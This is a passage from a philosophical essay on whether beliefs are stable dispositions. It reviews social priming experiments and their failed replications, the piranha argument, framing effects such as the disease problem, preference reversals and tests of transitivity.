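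The line between random error and irrelevant cues is also less sharp than the list suggests. Suppose ten trivial features of a room each push her price up or down by $1, independently of one another. Her prices will have a standard deviation of √10, or about $3, and an experimenter who hasn't noticed these features will call the variation random. Nobody would say she has no opinion about rain because her price varies by about $3. So for step 2, a cue must be irrelevant and also make a large difference to what she does.

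### Is a narrower disposition still a belief?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They hold that it has only the narrower disposition to break when struck without its packing. A defender of the constitutive claim can likewise say that the woman has two narrower dispositions, to pay $60 for a ticket on white paper and $45 for one on blue, and that both may be stable.

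This reply refutes step 2 as it stands, because a tendency that depends on circumstances is still a tendency. But the reply is easy to make, since it would also work for someone whose price depended on the exact second her friend asked. For each second, she would have a disposition to name a certain price, but it doesn't follow that she has an opinion about rain.

We attribute beliefs to explain what people do in many situations. The belief that it will probably rain explains why the woman packs an umbrella, moves a picnic indoors and tells her neighbour to take in the washing. A disposition to pay $60 for tickets on white paper explains none of this. Step 2 is more plausible if we rewrite it so that her dispositions amount to a belief only when they are consistent across the situations in which the belief is supposed to explain her behaviour.

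Suppose that the colour of the paper changes only her price. On blue paper she pays $45, but she still packs the umbrella, says that it will probably rain, and is surprised if it doesn't. She matches in almost every respect the stereotype for believing that rain is likely, so she clearly believes it, even though her price on blue paper is a poor guide to her credence.

Alternatively, all her dispositions might shift together. Whenever there is blue paper in the room, she pays $45, leaves the umbrella, says that it will probably stay dry, and is surprised by rain. A credence of 0.6 explains everything she does around white paper, and a credence of 0.45 explains everything she does around blue. She will have trouble with plans, because she will move the picnic indoors when she is in the white kitchen and back outside when she is in the blue study. But this is more like changing her mind for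 no good reason than like having no opinion. Her beliefs are irrational and short-lived, and each explains her conduct only while she stays in one room.

The constitutive claim faces its worst case when each response follows a different cue. Suppose her price for a bet on rain depends on the paper, her packing on the music playing in the hall, and her remarks on which chair she is sitting in. Learning her price would then not help an observer predict whether she will take an umbrella. Each disposition would be real, but no credence in rain would explain them as a group. This pattern would support the conclusion that there is no fact about what she believes. Many cases fall between this one and the others, and the dispositionalist has no exact figure for how consistent her responses must be.

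### What an experiment would have to show

According to step 3, people's responses often change when irrelevant cues change. That could be true even if only their prices changed, which would not count against their having beliefs. To support the conclusion, experiments would have to show that people's responses diverge from one another.

Suppose an experimenter gives 200 people the same forecast and a rain ticket, tossing a coin for each person to choose white or blue paper. She records their prices, asks them how likely rain is, and notes who takes a free umbrella when leaving. If the average price is $60 on white paper and $57 on blue, the colour probably affects someone's price. Blue paper could produce that gap by lowering everyone's price by $3, or by lowering the prices of one person in five by $15. A $3 drop looks like a small change in a steady opinion. A $15 drop would take someone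 who starts at $60 from thinking rain is more likely than not to thinking it is less likely than not.

To tell these apart, she could bring everyone back a week later and give them the same forecast with the colours swapped. People whose prices followed the colour would be sensitive to the cue. Those who had paid $45 on blue and kept to it on white would be more like people who had changed their minds, or who had made up a price the first time and remembered it. She would have to make this comparison carefully, because Davidson and Carlsmith found that the mere act of choosing affects later choices.

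She would also have to check that the cue is irrelevant to the participants. Some of them might suppose that blue tickets come from a more cautious weather service. If the difference disappears once they are told that a coin decided the colour, they had been treating the colour as evidence, and their responses were more reasonable than they looked. If the difference remains, she should check how often people carry umbrellas and what probabilities they state. If these stay the same, only the price they put on the ticket is unstable. If these fall with the price, the colour has shifted the whole opinion. To show that people have no opinion to shift, she would need to find that different cues control the different responses.

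Finally, the conclusion in step 4 is that there is "often" no fact about what a person believes, so it matters which beliefs the experiments test. Nobody expects blue paper to change how much someone would bet that they have a head. Large shifts are more likely on questions that people have never considered, but there they may be forming an opinion as they answer, as when someone works out 17 × 6. If so, the shifts would show that they had no settled belief beforehand, which a dispositionalist can readily accept. The experiments would challenge her view only if they found similar shifts in beliefs that people already rely on.

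## Does social priming change what people do?

From the mid-1990s, many social psychologists thought that real people were much like the imaginary woman who pays less for a rain ticket on blue paper. They reported that a few incidental words, or a few minutes spent imagining someone else's life, could change how fast people walked, how well they did in a quiz and how willing they were to help, without their noticing. If these social priming effects were real, they would be direct evidence for step 3 of the instability argument, the claim that people's responses often change when irrelevant cues change.

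### From recognising words to walking slowly

Social priming grew out of research on word recognition. In a typical experiment, people see a string of letters and decide as quickly as they can whether it is a word. They recognise "nurse" faster after seeing "doctor" than after "airplane", as *On the psychology of environmental preferences* recounts. The usual explanation is that seeing a word partly activates related concepts in memory, which then come to mind more easily. Shanks, a critic of social priming, says in *Misunderstanding the Behavior Priming Controversy* that nobody disputes effects of this kind, which psychologists have found in hundreds of studies. These effects don't threaten the view that beliefs are dispositions, because someone who is slightly slower to recognise "nurse" after "airplane" still has the same beliefs about nurses.

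A bolder idea was that activating a concept could change how a person behaves. Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, had 34 New York University students unscramble sentences containing words about rudeness, words about politeness, or neither. Each student then had to find the experimenter, who was in a staged conversation. Students who had seen rude words waited 326 seconds on average before interrupting, compared with 519 seconds after neutral words and 558 after polite ones. But 21 of the 34 never interrupted within the ten-minute limit, so these averages depend partly on the limit the researchers chose.

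In their next experiment, which became famous, thirty students each unscrambled 30 sets of words. Some students' sets included words associated with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo" and "wrinkle", but none that referred to slowness. The experimenter then thanked each student and said that the elevator was down the hall. A confederate with a hidden stopwatch timed the first 9.75 metres of the walk. Students who had seen the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. The team repeated the experiment with 30 more students and got 8.20 and 7.23 seconds. Both differences were statistically significant, meaning gaps this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the words had no effect. In a separate check with 19 students, only one noticed any connection with old age, and that student couldn't say how the words might affect anyone's behaviour.

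Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) puts the two effects at 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations, which is very large for such a slight cause. But with only 15 students in each group, the difference between the groups has to reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant. If journals mostly publish significant results, published small studies will show large effects whether or not the true effect is large.

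### Repeating the walk in Brussels

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, tried the experiment on 120 students in Brussels, with hidden infrared sensors in place of the stopwatch. Students who had seen the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others 6.39. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction from the one in New York.

They then asked whether experimenters' expectations could produce the effect. They told five experimenters that the old-age words would make students walk more slowly, and another five that the words would make them walk faster. They made it obvious to the experimenters which students had seen the words. Each experimenter's first participant was a confederate who acted as predicted. Fifty real students took part, and the team timed them both with the sensors and with a stopwatch operated by the experimenters.

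| What the experimenter expected of primed students | Timed by | Primed students | Unprimed students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower walking | Sensors | 6.95 s | 6.52 s |
| Slower walking | Stopwatch | 7.25 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Sensors | 6.07 s | 6.01 s |
| Faster walking | Stopwatch | 5.80 s | 6.43 s |

Primed students did walk more slowly when their experimenter expected them to. When the experimenter expected them to walk faster, the sensors showed no effect of the words, and the apparent speeding-up came from stopwatch errors. Unprimed students also walked more slowly for the experimenters who expected priming to slow people down, so the students were probably responding to something in how those experimenters behaved. But this experiment was as small as the original ones, with only about a dozen students in each condition, so its results deserve similar caution.

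Doyen's team in Brussels suspected that the experimenter in New York might have known which students had seen the old-age words. The 1996 paper says that he prepared the packets in advance and picked them at random so that he wouldn't know. He could still have glanced at a student's sheet, which Doyen's team found easy to do by accident. Bargh replied to their study in a blog post that he later took down. According to Replication Index, he objected that the team had put an old-age word in all 30 items, which might have made students aware of the theme. This objection is weak because his own paper lists 28 such words for a 30-item task. He also suggested that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness. This is possible, although the team had surveyed 80 people about which words they associated with old age.

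Replication Index combined all 15 tests of the old-age words published by 2012, correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes. It estimated an effect of 0.42 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.71). If 0.42 were correct, an experiment with 30 students would have about a one in five chance of a significant result, and two successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. One study from 2011 found a clear effect of 0.70, but in 1998 a Dutch team had found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant. Few people noticed, because the team's main result was that other students walked faster after they had also judged a particular old person, the Dutch Queen Mother.

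### Professors, hooligans and money

Answers to quiz questions have much more to do with belief than walking speed does, because a tendency to say "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia is part of what a dispositionalist means by believing that Canberra is the capital. In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people who had imagined being a professor did 13% better in a trivia test than people who had imagined being a soccer hooligan.

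O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested social priming in laboratories around the world, using a plan that Dijksterhuis had vetted. Students wrote for five minutes about being a typical professor or a typical hooligan, then answered 30 general-knowledge questions. Forty laboratories collected data, and 23 recruited enough men and women to meet rules the team had set in advance. Among the 4,493 students in those 23 laboratories, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.14 percentage points, less than a twentieth of one question.

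Even if the effect had been real, it would not have shown that the students had no beliefs about the answers. A student who can't remember "Canberra" after writing about hooligans for five minutes may well remember it an hour later. A representationalist would say that the writing task made a stored belief harder to retrieve, and a dispositionalist could say that it masked her disposition to give the answer.

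Money priming is harder to assess. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* describes a report by Kathleen Vohs, Nicole Mead and Miranda Goode that reminders of money made people work harder at difficult tasks and made them less willing to help others. Shanks lists a 2015 study of whether such reminders change people's political views among the failed replications. That failure counts against the idea that thoughts of money affect conduct in general, but the study didn't test whether they make people less helpful. If reminders of money do make people less helpful, they might do so by changing what people want, without changing what they believe.

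*Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* reports three replications of studies on how people weigh a reward now against a reward later. Thinking about death or poverty had no effect on these choices. Imagining the future did, but the future is relevant to someone deciding whether to wait.

### What happens when other teams repeat the studies?

Psychology in general has had trouble with replication. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, published its attempts to repeat 100 findings. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications.

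Social priming has a worse replication record. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) reviews 70 attempts to repeat social priming experiments as exactly as possible, covering 49 findings. Of the 18 attempts that included at least one author of the original study, 12 found a significant effect in the original direction. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams did, and their average effect was 0.002 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03.

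Some defenders of priming say that its effects depend on circumstances not yet identified, and that the original researchers may be better at creating them. If so, people's responses would be even less stable than the original studies suggested, since they would also depend on trivial differences between laboratories. But independent teams should sometimes have found the right circumstances by chance. Suppose an effect appears in one setting in ten, and a replication always detects it when it is there. The chance that 52 replications would all miss it is 0.9⁵², or about 0.4%. It is more likely that most of these effects don't exist, and that the original researchers' successes are partly due to how they ran or analysed their studies.

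Reviews of the whole literature are more favourable. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues combined 352 effects from 133 studies in which people saw words connected with an action or a goal. They found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation, and stronger effects for goals that people valued. They judged that publication bias had made little difference. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, combined 862 effects from 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations.

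Shanks objects that the 2016 meta-analysis contains statistically significant evidence of publication bias. He adds that the Open Science Collaboration repeated two of its apparently successful studies with much greater statistical power, and both attempts failed. Replication Index makes a similar point about the larger review. For some of the studies that Dai and colleagues included, researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to leave a failure unpublished or to keep changing the analysis until it shows an effect. The average effect in those studies was 0.02. If the true effect were close to 0.37, registering a plan should not have made it disappear.

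Sherman and Rivers (2021), in *A Final Word on Train Wrecks*, reply that replicating particular chosen studies does not systematically test the field. They are right that 49 findings are a small and perhaps unrepresentative selection. Mac Giolla and colleagues also left out experiments that compare the same person across conditions, and the best evidence for priming comes from an experiment of that kind.

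### Can a word make someone bet?

In "Replicable Effects of Primes on Human Behavior" (2016), Keith Payne, Jazmin Brown-Iannuzzi and Chris Loersch report six experiments on decisions to bet or pass. These experiments are the closest priming research has come to the dispositions Ramsey and de Finetti cared about.

*Social Priming* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants played a simple game based on blackjack. They saw two cards on a screen and chose whether to bet or pass. The researchers told them that a higher total gave them a better chance of winning. Before each choice, a word appeared for 300 milliseconds. It was "bet", "gamble" or "wager" on some trials, and "pass", "fold" or "stay" on others. On the trials the researchers cared about, the cards had middling values and the computer decided at random whether a bet would win, so the word carried no information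 about the outcome.

People bet more often after a betting word than after a passing word, but only when their cards were mediocre. They bet on very good hands and passed on very bad ones, whatever the word was. Shanks accepts that the experiments firmly establish that words can influence such decisions, but has reservations about one experiment in which the word appeared too briefly for most people to see.

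Payne and his colleagues think that the word brings the idea of betting to mind, and that the player mistakes this for her own assessment of the cards. If so, the cue affects what she believes, at least for a moment, because it makes her hand seem better than it is. Shanks offers a simpler explanation, on which she adds up everything that favours betting and the word counts for a little. In his model, the evidence for betting is

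E = T + WV − 12.5,

where T is the total of the two cards, V is +1 for a betting word and −1 for a passing word, and W is the weight she gives to the word. Subtracting 12.5 sets the evidence at zero for an average hand. The probability that she bets is then

P(bet) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.7E)).

Shanks sets W at 0.3 for people who are trying to ignore the word. With a total of 13, replacing a passing word with a betting word raises the probability of a bet from 53.5% to 63.6%. With a total of 17, the same change raises it only from 95.0% to 96.6%. The word has the same weight in both cases but less effect when the cards already make a bet likely.

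This matters for measuring belief because a betting method looks for the point at which someone is indifferent, and that is where a stray word influences her choice most. But a large change in how often she bets can accompany a small change in the point of indifference. In Shanks's model, she is indifferent at a card total of 12.8 after a passing word and 12.2 after a betting word. If the woman with the rain ticket were like this, an irrelevant word might often reverse her decision about a ticket priced close to what she thinks it is worth, but it would not lead her to buy one she thinks is badly overpriced. On this evidence, her disposition to bet is unstable only for close decisions, and an interpreter could describe her credence as roughly 0.6 without much error.

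Payne and his colleagues recorded choices, so their data don't show whether the players' estimates of their chances also changed. A player with a mediocre hand had no good reason to prefer betting or passing. Because the outcomes were random, she lost nothing by following the word, and Shanks points out that this would save her some effort. To find out whether the word affects belief, experimenters could ask players on some rounds how likely they are to win, or let them choose between betting on the hand and betting on a coin with a known bias.

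The team also claimed that the words work automatically, outside people's control. In two experiments, they told some participants to ignore the word and told others that it was a useful hint. They then estimated a controlled influence C and an automatic influence A:

C = (rate of following the word as a hint) − (rate of following it when ignoring it)

A = (rate of following it when ignoring it)/(1 − C).

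Shanks shows that A can be above 0.5 without any automatic influence, although a value above 0.5 was supposed to reveal one. Suppose people can ignore the word completely, perhaps by closing their eyes. They will still do what it suggests half the time, by chance. If they follow it 62% of the time when they think it is a hint, C is 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.12 and A is 0.5/0.88, or about 0.57, even though the word has no automatic influence. The instability argument relies only on the finding that words changed people's bets, which this objection doesn't affect.

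The experiments also probably do not vindicate social priming in general. The participants made their choices within seconds of seeing the word, whereas Shanks notes that the delay was around three to eight minutes in the studies Weingarten and colleagues reviewed. One controversial study claimed that a single glimpse of an American flag affected people's politics for up to eight months. An effect that lasts two seconds can still change a bet, which is enough for a philosopher looking for unstable dispositions, though a disposition that a word disturbs for two seconds is steadier than one it disturbs for months.

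### The piranha argument

Researchers have reported many large effects of small cues, perhaps too many for all of them to be real. Tosh, Gelman and colleagues (2021) argue in *The piranha problem* that there can't be many large effects on the same outcome, and they name social priming as one of the fields that has suffered from ignoring this. The title refers to the idea that large piranhas in a small pond would eat one another.

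The simplest version takes a few lines to prove. Let Y be some outcome, such as how fast people walk, and let X₁ to Xₖ be causes that are uncorrelated with one another. Scale each of these to have a variance of 1, and let rᵢ be the correlation between Xᵢ and Y. If we subtract from Y everything that the causes predict, the remainder is Y − (r₁X₁ + … + rₖXₖ), and its variance is

1 − (r₁² + … + rₖ²).

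A variance can't be negative, so the squared correlations can't add up to more than 1. If there are k causes and every correlation is at least r, then kr² ≤ 1, so k is at most 1/r². For r = 0.3 this is about 11.1, so there can be at most 11 causes.

Suppose that seeing old-age words adds a second to the walk down the corridor, and that other uncorrelated cues like it each affect a random half of the students. Each cue then adds 0.25 to the variance of the walking times. In the first Brussels experiment, the unprimed students' times had a standard deviation of 1.11 seconds, or a variance of 1.23. At most four such cues could fit within that variance, and four would leave only 0.23 for everything else, including leg length and whether students were in a hurry.

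The argument has three limits. It restricts only causes of the same outcome, so it allows one large effect on walking, another on quiz scores and another on helping. It also concerns correlations across a whole population, so it hardly limits rare cues. If each cue affected only one student in a hundred, the bound would allow more than a hundred of them, each adding a full second for the students it affected. Finally, the bound doesn't imply that people respond mostly to good reasons. Eleven irrelevant cues that each correlate at 0.3 with what people would pay for a rain ticket would account for 99% of the variation in price, leaving 1% for everything else, including the weather forecast.

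So the piranha argument can't show that dispositions are stable, but it does rule out supporting step 3 with a collection of experiments in which dozens of common cues each have a large effect on the same response. Most of those effects would have to be much smaller than reported.

### What do failed replications show about dispositions?

A failed replication removes a reason to think that people's responses are unstable, but doesn't by itself show that they are stable. Students whose walking speed isn't affected by the word "bingo" might still pay less for a ticket on blue paper. Framing effects, in which people respond differently to two descriptions of the same options, have held up much better than priming, according to The Experimental Philosophy Blog.

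A failed replication is also more informative when it has more participants. The Brussels study, with 120 students, could not rule out a small effect, but the trivia study, with 4,493, makes an average effect large enough to matter unlikely. The trivia result is positive evidence of stability, but only for one response and one cue.

Even a precise average can hide changes in individuals. If the old-age words made half the students a second slower and the other half a second faster, the average time would stay the same, but the standard deviation would rise from 1.11 seconds to √(1.11² + 1²), or about 1.5. In the first Brussels experiment, the primed students' times did have a larger standard deviation, 2.15 seconds, but this is weak evidence that the words pushed students in opposite directions. To produce that much variation, the words would have had to change each student's time by about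 1.8 seconds on a six-second walk. A single student who took 20 seconds, perhaps after stopping to tie a shoelace, would account for nearly all of the increase.

Researchers can also look for opposite shifts by guessing which people move which way. In two unpublished studies before the large replication, Dijksterhuis and his colleagues had found the professor effect in men but not in women. O'Donnell and colleagues checked for this and found no difference between the sexes. But there are many other ways to divide people, and a researcher who tries enough of them will find a difference by chance.

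A better method is to test the same people repeatedly. Payne's experiments did this, and Shanks reports individual results from the one in which the word appeared for 12 milliseconds. Of 115 participants, 53 tended to follow the word, 46 tended to do the opposite, and 16 did neither. People may have had opposite dispositions, but we would expect roughly the same split if the word had no effect and everyone's small tendency was luck. One could test this by splitting each person's trials into two halves. If people who went against the word in one half mostly did so again in the other, they would have a real disposition to do the opposite, which the average would have hidden.

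None of these experiments measured several responses to the same proposition, so they can't show whether a person's bets, remarks and expectations shift together or follow different cues.

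## Which shifts in judgement have held up under replication?

The instability argument does not need evidence from priming. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues gave the same short experiments to 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. Two were priming studies, in which people saw American flags in photographs or a faint picture of banknotes behind the questions. Neither had a detectable effect on their political opinions. A third changed only the wording of a choice. People's answers shifted in the predicted direction across the combined samples, and the shift was statistically significant in 31 of the 36 samples individually.

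### The disease problem

The wording experiment comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted, and to choose between two programmes. One group read how many people each programme would save, and another read how many would die.

| Description | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain programme |
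|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

Both groups faced the same two programmes, because if 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university teachers and doctors. The effect in the replication was about half as large as in the original, at 0.60 standard deviations compared with 1.13. That corresponds to a gap of a little under 30 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original. The effect was about the same size in the United States and abroad, and in laboratories and online.

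Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by saying that people value gains and losses from a reference point, and that each extra life counts for less the further the total is from that point. Suppose, for simplicity, that people value a number of lives by its square root. When they think about lives saved, the certain programme is worth √200 = 14.1 and the risky one ⅓ × √600 = 8.2, so they choose certainty. When they think about deaths, the certain programme is worth −√400 = −20 and the risky one −⅔ × √600 = −16.3, so they gamble. The same rule produces both choices, and the description changes only the reference point.

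Participants were also told to treat the stated consequences as exact. The results don't suggest that the two groups disagreed about how many people would live. The description changed their preferences, which matters for belief mainly because Ramsey, de Finetti and Davidson all work out beliefs from preferences.

Another replicated effect does concern what people say they believe. In an anchoring experiment, people see a number that is clearly too high or too low and then estimate a quantity, such as the population of Chicago or the height of Mount Everest. Their estimates move towards the number. Klein and colleagues found this in every sample for all four quantities they tried. But someone who has no idea of Chicago's population could reasonably take the experimenter's number as a hint, so the number isn't clearly irrelevant.

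### Choosing one ticket and pricing the other higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that the same person may rank two gambles differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. People often choose the gamble with the better chance of winning but often put the higher price on the one with the bigger prize. Tversky and Kahneman cite several later studies in which violations of the rules of rational choice persisted when people played for real money.

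Suppose the woman with the rain ticket is considering two other tickets. The cup ticket pays $100 if the local football team wins the cup. The bag ticket pays $25 if she draws a red ball from a bag of ten balls, eight of them red. She chooses the bag ticket. Her friend then asks what sum of money would be exactly as good as each ticket, and she says $19 for the bag ticket and $27 for the cup ticket.

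De Finetti's ratio puts her credence that the team will win at 27/100, or 0.27, but her choice implies a lower one. If money is worth its face value to her, the bag ticket is worth 0.8 × 25 = $20. She prefers it to the cup ticket, so 100*P* must be less than 20, and her credence *P* is below 0.2.

No set of credences and utilities makes sense of her choice of the bag ticket. However she values money, $27 is better than $19, so the cup ticket should be better than the bag ticket. We therefore can't reconcile these figures, as we often could in the earlier examples, by supposing that money is worth something other than its face value to her. Her friend can also profit from her choice. He gives her the cup ticket, lets her swap it for the bag ticket, buys the bag ticket from her for $19, and sells her the cup ticket for $27. She ends up with the ticket she started with and $8 less.

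Tversky and Kahneman blame a severe anchoring bias in pricing. A person setting a price may start from the $100 prize and come down too little, whereas she gives more weight to the eight red balls when she chooses.

Slovic and other psychologists came to think that people often construct a preference when asked for one, because they have none ready to report. Different questions prompt different methods of construction, which can give conflicting results. This is close to Chater's view that the mind improvises. Tversky and Kahneman compare the effect of a frame to the way a change of viewpoint can alter which of two mountains looks taller. The mountains have true heights, but Tversky and Kahneman say there is no such objective standard for preferences. Someone who discovers that her preferences conflict may have no way to find out which was right.

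She may still have steady dispositions. If she names $27 every time and chooses the bag every time, both responses are reliable, but she lacks a single ranking of the tickets. She needn't be constructing her opinion of the team, either. She may have said all season that it has about one chance in five, and booked a holiday for the day of the final. Then she has a steady credence of about 0.2, and her method of pricing overstates it. Only someone who identifies credences with prices has to say that she is more confident than that.

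### Does framing reveal unstable intuitions?

Knobe (2025) argues in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* that psychologists were wrong to treat priming and framing effects as evidence for the same picture of the mind. He reports three intuitions about the disease problem: the certain programme is right on the first description, the risky programme is right on the second, and the right answer can't differ between them. They can't all be true, but he has all three at once and none of them wavers. He compares this to a visual illusion, which persists after one learns that it is an illusion.

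He had already drawn the distinction in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021). He says there that researchers testing whether intuitions are unstable should give everyone the same question and vary something else, such as whether people feel disgusted. An experiment that gives people different questions can show only that their intuitions are inconsistent. He counts framing experiments among these, and adds that framing effects appear in many cultures, which suggests that the inconsistency is itself stable. Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accuse him of misrepresenting the wider research on differences between groups. But Klein and colleagues found similar results for the disease problem at home and abroad, which supports him on that case.

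His argument depends on counting the two descriptions as two questions. If beliefs and preferences are attitudes to propositions, the descriptions amount to one question, and a person whose answer depends on the wording has no settled answer to it. If we instead ask how she responds to each wording, she may have two settled answers. Step 3 is only the claim that responses change with irrelevant cues, so a framing effect can support it however steady each answer is. But steady answers to each wording would make her predictable and give an interpreter something to explain.

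Bermúdez (2022), in *Rational framing effects*, gives almost the opposite account of the disease problem, in which one frame primes people to avoid risk and the other primes them to seek it. If so, reading about deaths might put someone in a frame of mind in which the certain programme no longer appeals to her at all. In a comment on his own post, Knobe agrees that the key question is whether a frame temporarily changes how a person thinks or whether she can feel drawn both ways at once.

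Experiments that show each person only one description can't settle this. Suppose everyone has a fixed answer to each description, and the two groups in 1981 were alike. Then the share of students who would choose the certain option only when reading about lives must exceed the share who would choose it only when reading about deaths by 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. So at least half of the students would change their answer with the description, and as many as 94% might, with the other 6% gambling both times. But perhaps nobody has a fixed answer. The results would be the same if every student had a 72% chance of choosing the certain option when reading about lives and a 22% chance when reading about deaths.

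Tversky and Kahneman did ask some people to make both choices in an inconsistent pair. They gave 150 students two decisions together and told them to look at both before answering. The first offered a certain gain of $240 or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second offered a certain loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the students, 73% chose the certain gain and the risky loss. Combined, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When another 86 students saw the combined gambles, all of them chose the better one.

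Most of the 150 students therefore made two conflicting choices within a few minutes. This fits Knobe's view that people hold inconsistent intuitions without noticing. Playing for small sums of real money made little difference, since 60% of a new group still chose the worse combination. However, each student answered each question only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether their answers were stable. It also doesn't show whether the certain gain would still have tempted people after they had seen the combined gambles, the way an illusion persists even when people know about it.

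In *Conflicting Intuitions*, Knobe (2026) looks for opposing intuitions within individuals. His main example is a study in which each participant judged four cases of possible rule-breaking. In two of them someone broke the letter of a rule but respected its purpose, and in the other two someone did the reverse. Few participants judged by the letter in all four cases or by the purpose in all four. Knobe takes this as some evidence that each person feels both pulls in each case, but admits it is inconclusive. A person might instead have, say, a 65% chance of seeing any given case purely in terms of the letter. Her intuitions would then vary from case to case without her ever feeling a conflict. The study concerned rules about things like dogs in restaurants and didn't test frames.

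A frame could also weaken an intuition without reversing it. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free*, argues that even if people mostly keep the same moral intuitions across frames, we must still consider how frames affect the strength of those intuitions. An experiment that records only which answer people choose will miss that change, but a measure of credence should detect it.

### Asking the same question again and again

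If Knobe is right, someone who reads the same description several times should keep giving the same answer. To check this, we need to know how much people's answers vary when the question stays the same.

Tversky tried to find out in 1969, using five gambles. His participants chose between the two gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between. They often switched between the two. Tversky counted a person as preferring the gamble she chose more than half the time, as Davidson had done when he pooled his subjects' sessions. By this rule, some people's preferences seemed to run in a circle.

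Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), use an example to show how the majority rule can mislead. A student offers his adviser two meeting places at a time, chosen from an alumni centre, a library and a coffee shop, and she always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching.

| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
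| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

She prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, each on two days out of three. Under the majority rule her preferences are circular, but on any given day they form a consistent ranking. She also has a good reason for every change, but the student can't see those reasons from her choices.

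Regenwetter and colleagues therefore allow a person's ranking to change between occasions, provided that each ranking is transitive. This still limits her choices. If she prefers *x* to *y* on 90% of occasions and *y* to *z* on 90%, she must have both preferences, and so prefer *x* to *z*, on at least 80%. If she chooses *x* over *z* only 70% of the time, she fails this test, although she would pass under the majority rule. They re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found about as many failures as they would expect by chance if everyone's rankings were always transitive.

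Their test doesn't allow for mistakes. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, points out that someone might always prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, but press the wrong button or misread the question 10% of the time on those two pairs and 30% of the time on *x* and *z*. She would produce the figures of 90%, 90% and 70%, and would fail even though her preferences are transitive. The test can also pass people it should fail. Someone could spend a third of her time with circular preferences, a third with the opposite circle and a third with an orderly ranking, and the two circles would largely cancel out in her totals.

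Birnbaum's solution is to ask each question twice in every session. His true-and-error model assumes that a person's real preference stays put during a short session, so if she contradicts herself within it, at least one answer was a slip. Let *p* be the proportion of sessions in which she truly prefers *x* to *y*, and *e* her chance of a slip on that question. She gives two different answers in a session when she slips exactly once, which has a probability of

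2*e*(1 − *e*).

If she contradicts herself in 18% of sessions, *e* is 0.1. Her overall chance of choosing *x* is *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*, so we can work out *p* from how often she chooses *x*. Here are two people who each choose *x* 60% of the time.

| | True preference for *x* (*p*) | Slips (*e*) | Chooses *x* twice | Chooses *y* twice | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless but steady | 100% of sessions | 0.4 | 36% | 16% | 48% |
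| Careful but changeable | 62.5% of sessions | 0.1 | 51% | 31% | 18% |

An observer who knew only the 60% could not tell whether someone has a single preference and reports it badly, or has a preference that changes between sessions and usually reports it accurately.

Birnbaum had 22 people make each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. The gambles came from an earlier study and could lead to circular preferences. For instance, one gamble paid £15, £15 or £3 with equal chances, another always paid £10, and a third paid £27, £5 or £5 with equal chances. The first pays more than the second two times out of three, the second pays more than the third two times out of three, and the third pays more than the first five times out of nine. Anyone who always picked the gamble more likely to pay more would choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the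 first.

Most people's choices were consistent with transitive preferences, but seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least some of the time. Fourteen showed evidence that their true preferences had changed. For 21 of the 22, answers tended to differ more between sessions that were further apart, and this trend was significant for 15. That looks like gradual drift, since random slips would produce as many differences between neighbouring sessions as between distant ones.

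The experiment is good evidence that preferences among similar gambles are not fixed, but Birnbaum didn't vary any irrelevant cue. His participants may have changed their minds as they gained experience, much as the adviser changed hers with her timetable. The model also counts every reversal within a session as an error, even if a stray word on the screen briefly changed what someone wanted. A philosopher might call that change a very short-lived preference.

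The same design would test Knobe's claim about framing. People would see each description of the disease twice per session, over several sessions, mixed in with other questions. Someone who nearly always chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and the gamble when they were described as deaths, would have two stable but inconsistent dispositions. Someone who often gave different answers to the same description would be more like the person with the biased coins.

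### What becomes of the bets and the interpretations?

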